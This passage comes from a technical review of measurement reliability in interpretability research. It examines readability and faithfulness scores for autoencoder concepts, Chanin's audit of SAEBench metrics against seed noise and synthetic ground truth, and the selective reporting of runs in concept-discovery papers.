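| LLM-Score | GPT-4's simulated activations | Retest |
| GRAD-Loss | Change in the training loss after a small step | Consistency across batches |
| IN-UCI | How often words occur together, relative to chance | Consistency across batches |
| IN-UMass | How often one word occurs when another does | Consistency across batches |

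IN-UCI also has a problem with validity. One latent was active on compass directions such as "north" and "west". Of the 200 concepts, IN-EmbCos, which compares embeddings, ranked it first for readability and LLM-Score ranked it third, but IN-UCI ranked it 172nd. A passage often mentions only one direction, so these words rarely occur together even though they are related in meaning.

To test concurrent validity, three people rated every concept's readability from 1 to 5, separately for the input and output tokens. Kendall's τ between pairs of raters ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. The stated requirement for raters was high-school-level English, though Li and colleagues call them experts.

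#### The rejected score agreed with people

Li and colleagues recommend IN-EmbCos as a cheap substitute for human ratings of input readability. But LLM-Score, which they rejected, agreed with the ratings about as well.

| Correlation with human ratings | Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-EmbCos | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LLM-Score | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

If LLM-Score had a reliability of 0.8 and the human ratings 0.9, its Pearson correlation of 0.70 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.82. Averaging several runs would bring the observed figure closer to that. The average of n runs has a reliability of

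n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one run. Three runs would raise 0.8 to 0.92, above the standard. A failed retest can therefore be a reason to repeat a measurement rather than abandon it. In 2024 this was expensive, because LLM-Score cost about $1 per concept.

Even the measures that passed might be less reliable for sparse autoencoder latents alone. The sample also included neurons, which scored lower on average, and this wider range of concepts raises reliability.

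#### Agreement among faithfulness measures

The faithfulness measures had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another. Their correlations with readability were between 0 and 0.3, so concepts that people find easy to read do not necessarily affect the output much. Input and output readability were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.15.

Construct validity requires this pattern, but the evidence for convergence is modest. The faithfulness measures agreed most when they used the same edit or measured the change in output in the same way, so part of the agreement may come from the shared method. All of them also edit activations, so they could share any error caused by unnatural activations. With a correlation of 0.5, two researchers who use different measures may well pick different concepts as the most faithful.

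### An audit of SAEBench

Li and colleagues tested whether scores can distinguish between concepts. Researchers who design sparse autoencoders usually compare average scores for whole dictionaries, and often use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics, including RAVEL and the automated interpretation score. The other four work as follows:

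- **Sparse probing**, which Korznikov and colleagues also used, measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property from only the k most informative latents. The score is an average over tasks from five datasets.
- **sae-probes** does the same with 113 datasets, and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully by cross-validation.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. If every doctor in its training texts is a man and every nurse a woman, it can use gender to predict profession. Researchers remove the N latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. If the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.60, an unbiased one 0.90 and the repaired one 0.69, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30.
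- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one classifier for each of several professions, then removes the N latents that matter most to one of them. If the accuracy of that classifier falls by 0.15 and that of the others by 0.03 on average, the score is 0.12.

#### Noise on an unchanged autoencoder

Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column shows the smallest difference between two autoencoders' scores that is significant at the 5% level when each is evaluated once.

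| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
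| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

With 10 latents, the usual setting, TPP's variation was even higher, at 39%. But this percentage is high partly because the mean score is close to zero. TPP's standard deviation is 0.010 with either 10 or 500 latents, but its mean rises from 0.025 with 10 to 0.345 with 500. The smallest reliable difference is more informative, if researchers compare it with the differences they expect between autoencoders.

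RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average, the Disentangle score, varied by only 0.001, so the two must have moved in opposite directions from run to run. A researcher could rely on the Disentangle score from a single run, but not on the Cause or Iso score.

#### Newer language models as scorers

Chanin found that the automated interpretation score, averaged over the same 1,000 latents in every run, varied by only 0.002. Most individual errors cancel out in such an average. If the errors are independent, a single latent's score varies by √1,000 times as much, or about 0.06. The low noise of the average therefore doesn't show that newer language models have solved the problem that Li and colleagues found.

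The average varied by 0.004 when each run drew new latents, which corresponds to a total spread of about 0.13 for single latents. The reliability of one latent's score would then be 1 − (0.06/0.13)², or roughly 0.75, which is below the standard of 0.9. This estimate is very rough because it depends on rounded figures from five runs, and the same calculation for three other autoencoders gives values from 0 to 0.56.

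Scoring labels now costs less than it did. Chanin's repeated runs covered at least 20,000 latent scorings and cost about $30, or at most 0.15 cents each. Some of the saving comes from using detection instead of simulation. At that price, scoring each label several times is affordable even for a large dictionary.

#### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at regular intervals. Most metrics improved during training, but SCR and TPP sometimes got worse. SCR computed with 10 latents fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK autoencoders. TPP rose for all four autoencoders when computed with 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four when computed with 50 or more.

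Chanin treats these declines as errors in the metrics. Another possible explanation is that longer training sometimes makes an autoencoder worse at a particular task. For example, a latent for gender might split into many narrower ones, so that removing ten of them removes less of the bias. In that case, removing 500 latents should still work, but SCR declined with 500 as well.

#### Telling similar autoencoders apart

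Researchers often compare small variations of one design. Chanin imitated this with four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, training each with three seeds and evaluating it at nine points. The variance of each metric then has three sources: differences between the variants (V_variant), between seeds within a variant (V_seed) and between evaluation points within a run (V_point). The share due to the variants is

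V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_point)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, so Chanin used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference.

| Metric | Due to variant | Due to training seed | Due to evaluation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
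| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only seven of 34 scores passed. Four are basic reconstruction measures, and three of those compare an activation with its reconstruction in closely related ways. The other three are RAVEL's Disentangle score and the sae-probes scores with one and five latents.

For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came out best with each seed. Picking winners at random would produce more such cases, about 13, based on the probability of 0.38 that Chanin gives.

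The other 27 scores may still be good measures, because the four variants may be about equally good, and a valid score shouldn't then separate them. Among the scores that did separate them, with every seed, one variant did best on reconstruction error and another did best on sae-probes with five latents. Finding out which of these scores is right requires autoencoders of known quality.

#### Autoencoders of known quality

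SynthSAEBench, which Chanin also helped create, provides such autoencoders. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 planted directions, each representing a concept. Some concepts are arranged in trees, where a child concept can be active only if its parent is. For example, "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. Two children of the same parent are never active together. A few concepts are common and most are rare.

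Chanin used these data to train 35 autoencoders of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. The main measure of their true quality was the average cosine similarity between matched concept vectors and planted directions. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with this measure, where 1 means that the metric ranks the autoencoders correctly.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
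|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing figures come from tasks that combined planted concepts, including some too rare to expect the autoencoders to learn. Sparse probing did well on these tasks, but its scores bunched near the maximum on simpler tasks with a single planted concept. Nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on those with k = 16, although their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

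A control casts doubt on TPP's seemingly acceptable result with 500 latents. Chanin also computed TPP for planted concepts that the autoencoders were not expected to learn, where it should not track quality. Its correlation with quality there was 0.71, higher than for the concepts they should have learned.

SCR failed most clearly. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the planted directions, and even SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

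Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with quality changed from 0.90 to −0.10 between two variations of the artificial data, and considers this change too large to be due to chance. But each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders, and correlations from such small samples can easily differ this much by chance. The perfect autoencoder's rank is much stronger evidence.

Chanin applied a lenient standard, counting a metric as valid if it tracked either the average cosine or a measure of whether latents are active at the right times. On the tasks with one planted concept and k = 16, sparse probing had a correlation of 0.49 with the average cosine but −0.22 with the other measure. Sparse probing hardly penalises a latent for being active too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold.

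#### Metrics that the artificial data cannot test

The artificial data contain no language, so Chanin could not use them to test RAVEL or the automated interpretation score. Chanin got partial evidence about both from a different control, which shuffled the concept vectors in a Gemma Scope autoencoder so that each latent kept its activity pattern but received another latent's vector.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled vectors |
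|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Only RAVEL detected the change. The other three metrics depend entirely on when latents are active, so they can't show that a concept vector is right, even if their noise is low. Chanin still recommends reporting all four by default, along with reconstruction measures, and avoiding SCR and TPP. That advice makes sense if readers treat the three metrics other than RAVEL as evidence only about when latents are active.

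### What papers report

There appears to be no systematic count of how often papers on concept discovery include human tests, repeated seeds, random controls or sensitivity analyses. Surveys have concentrated on the methods. For example, *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) classifies ways of representing and discovering concepts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), an earlier survey by Poeta and colleagues lists types of architecture but doesn't document their weaknesses in detail. The 2025 survey catalogues the risks, but its list doesn't show how many papers check for them.

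A count would also need to allow for how researchers choose which runs to report. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) warn that users might keep retraining until concepts they like appear, though they don't document a case. Their method trains a generative model to find parts of an image whose removal changes a classifier's prediction. For example, removing the middle stroke turns an E into a C. Different runs can return different sets of concepts, and only people can judge whether a set is meaningful.

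If a pleasing concept appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a concept has a 10% chance of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in at least one of ten independent runs is 65%. A reader who sees only the chosen run cannot tell that the concept would be missing from nine out of ten runs.

Tran and colleagues' own measure of consistency also involves selection. They trained the model ten times and, to exclude failed training runs, compared only the four runs whose concepts affected the classifier most. This shows how similar successful runs are, but not how similar two ordinary runs would be. Two runs drawn at random from the ten have only a 13% chance of both being among those four.

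Extra training penalties made the concepts more consistent. One penalty favours concepts that change few pixels, and another favours concepts that only add or only remove pixels. These penalties make retraining less tempting, but they also build in the user's preferences. Different runs may then produce similar concepts because the penalties favour them, rather than because the classifier uses them.

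Reporting only the best of several evaluations can inflate a noisy score even if the autoencoder never changes. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For TPP with 50 latents, reporting the best of ten would raise the score from 0.094 to about 0.126, an increase of about a third.

### Remedies and their costs

Averaging repeated evaluations reduces noise. In Chanin's formula, the smallest reliable difference after S runs of each autoencoder is

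t × s × √(2/S)

where s is the standard deviation of a single run and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For TPP with 50 latents, it falls from 0.083 with one run to about 0.048 with three and 0.031 with five. (Chanin gives smaller values for three and five runs, which don't follow from the formula.) Most SAEBench metrics take 20 to 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so five runs of one metric take roughly two to three hours.

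Researchers have to retrain the autoencoder to average out the variation between training seeds, because repeating the evaluation doesn't remove it. This variation made up 71% of the variance for sparse probing with one latent. Chanin's 12 Matryoshka variants took about 36 H100-hours to train, or three hours each. The four autoencoders in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka comparison took about 12 hours each, because they processed five times as much text. Evaluating all the intermediate versions took far longer, at 500 to 650 hours.

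Better test design can require much less computation. Chanin credits the stability of sae-probes to its 113 datasets and cross-validated classifiers. Running sae-probes takes only 5 to 15 minutes per autoencoder once the language model's activations are stored. For automated interpretation, Chanin suggests replacing random samples of latents with a reproducible selection that carries over between training runs. This is difficult when many latents in one run have no counterpart in another.

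Human ratings remain the main reference for readability, but they are slow to collect. Li and colleagues' three raters had up to five minutes for each of 200 concepts, or up to 50 hours in total. An automatic score can reduce the work by screening a large dictionary first, but people should also rate some of the concepts it rejects. A screen like IN-UCI, for example, would have discarded the latent for compass directions without anyone noticing.

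Researchers can prevent selection among runs by fixing the number of runs and the rule for excluding failures before they start, then publishing the results of every run. This requires no extra computing, although the concepts they can show may be less appealing.
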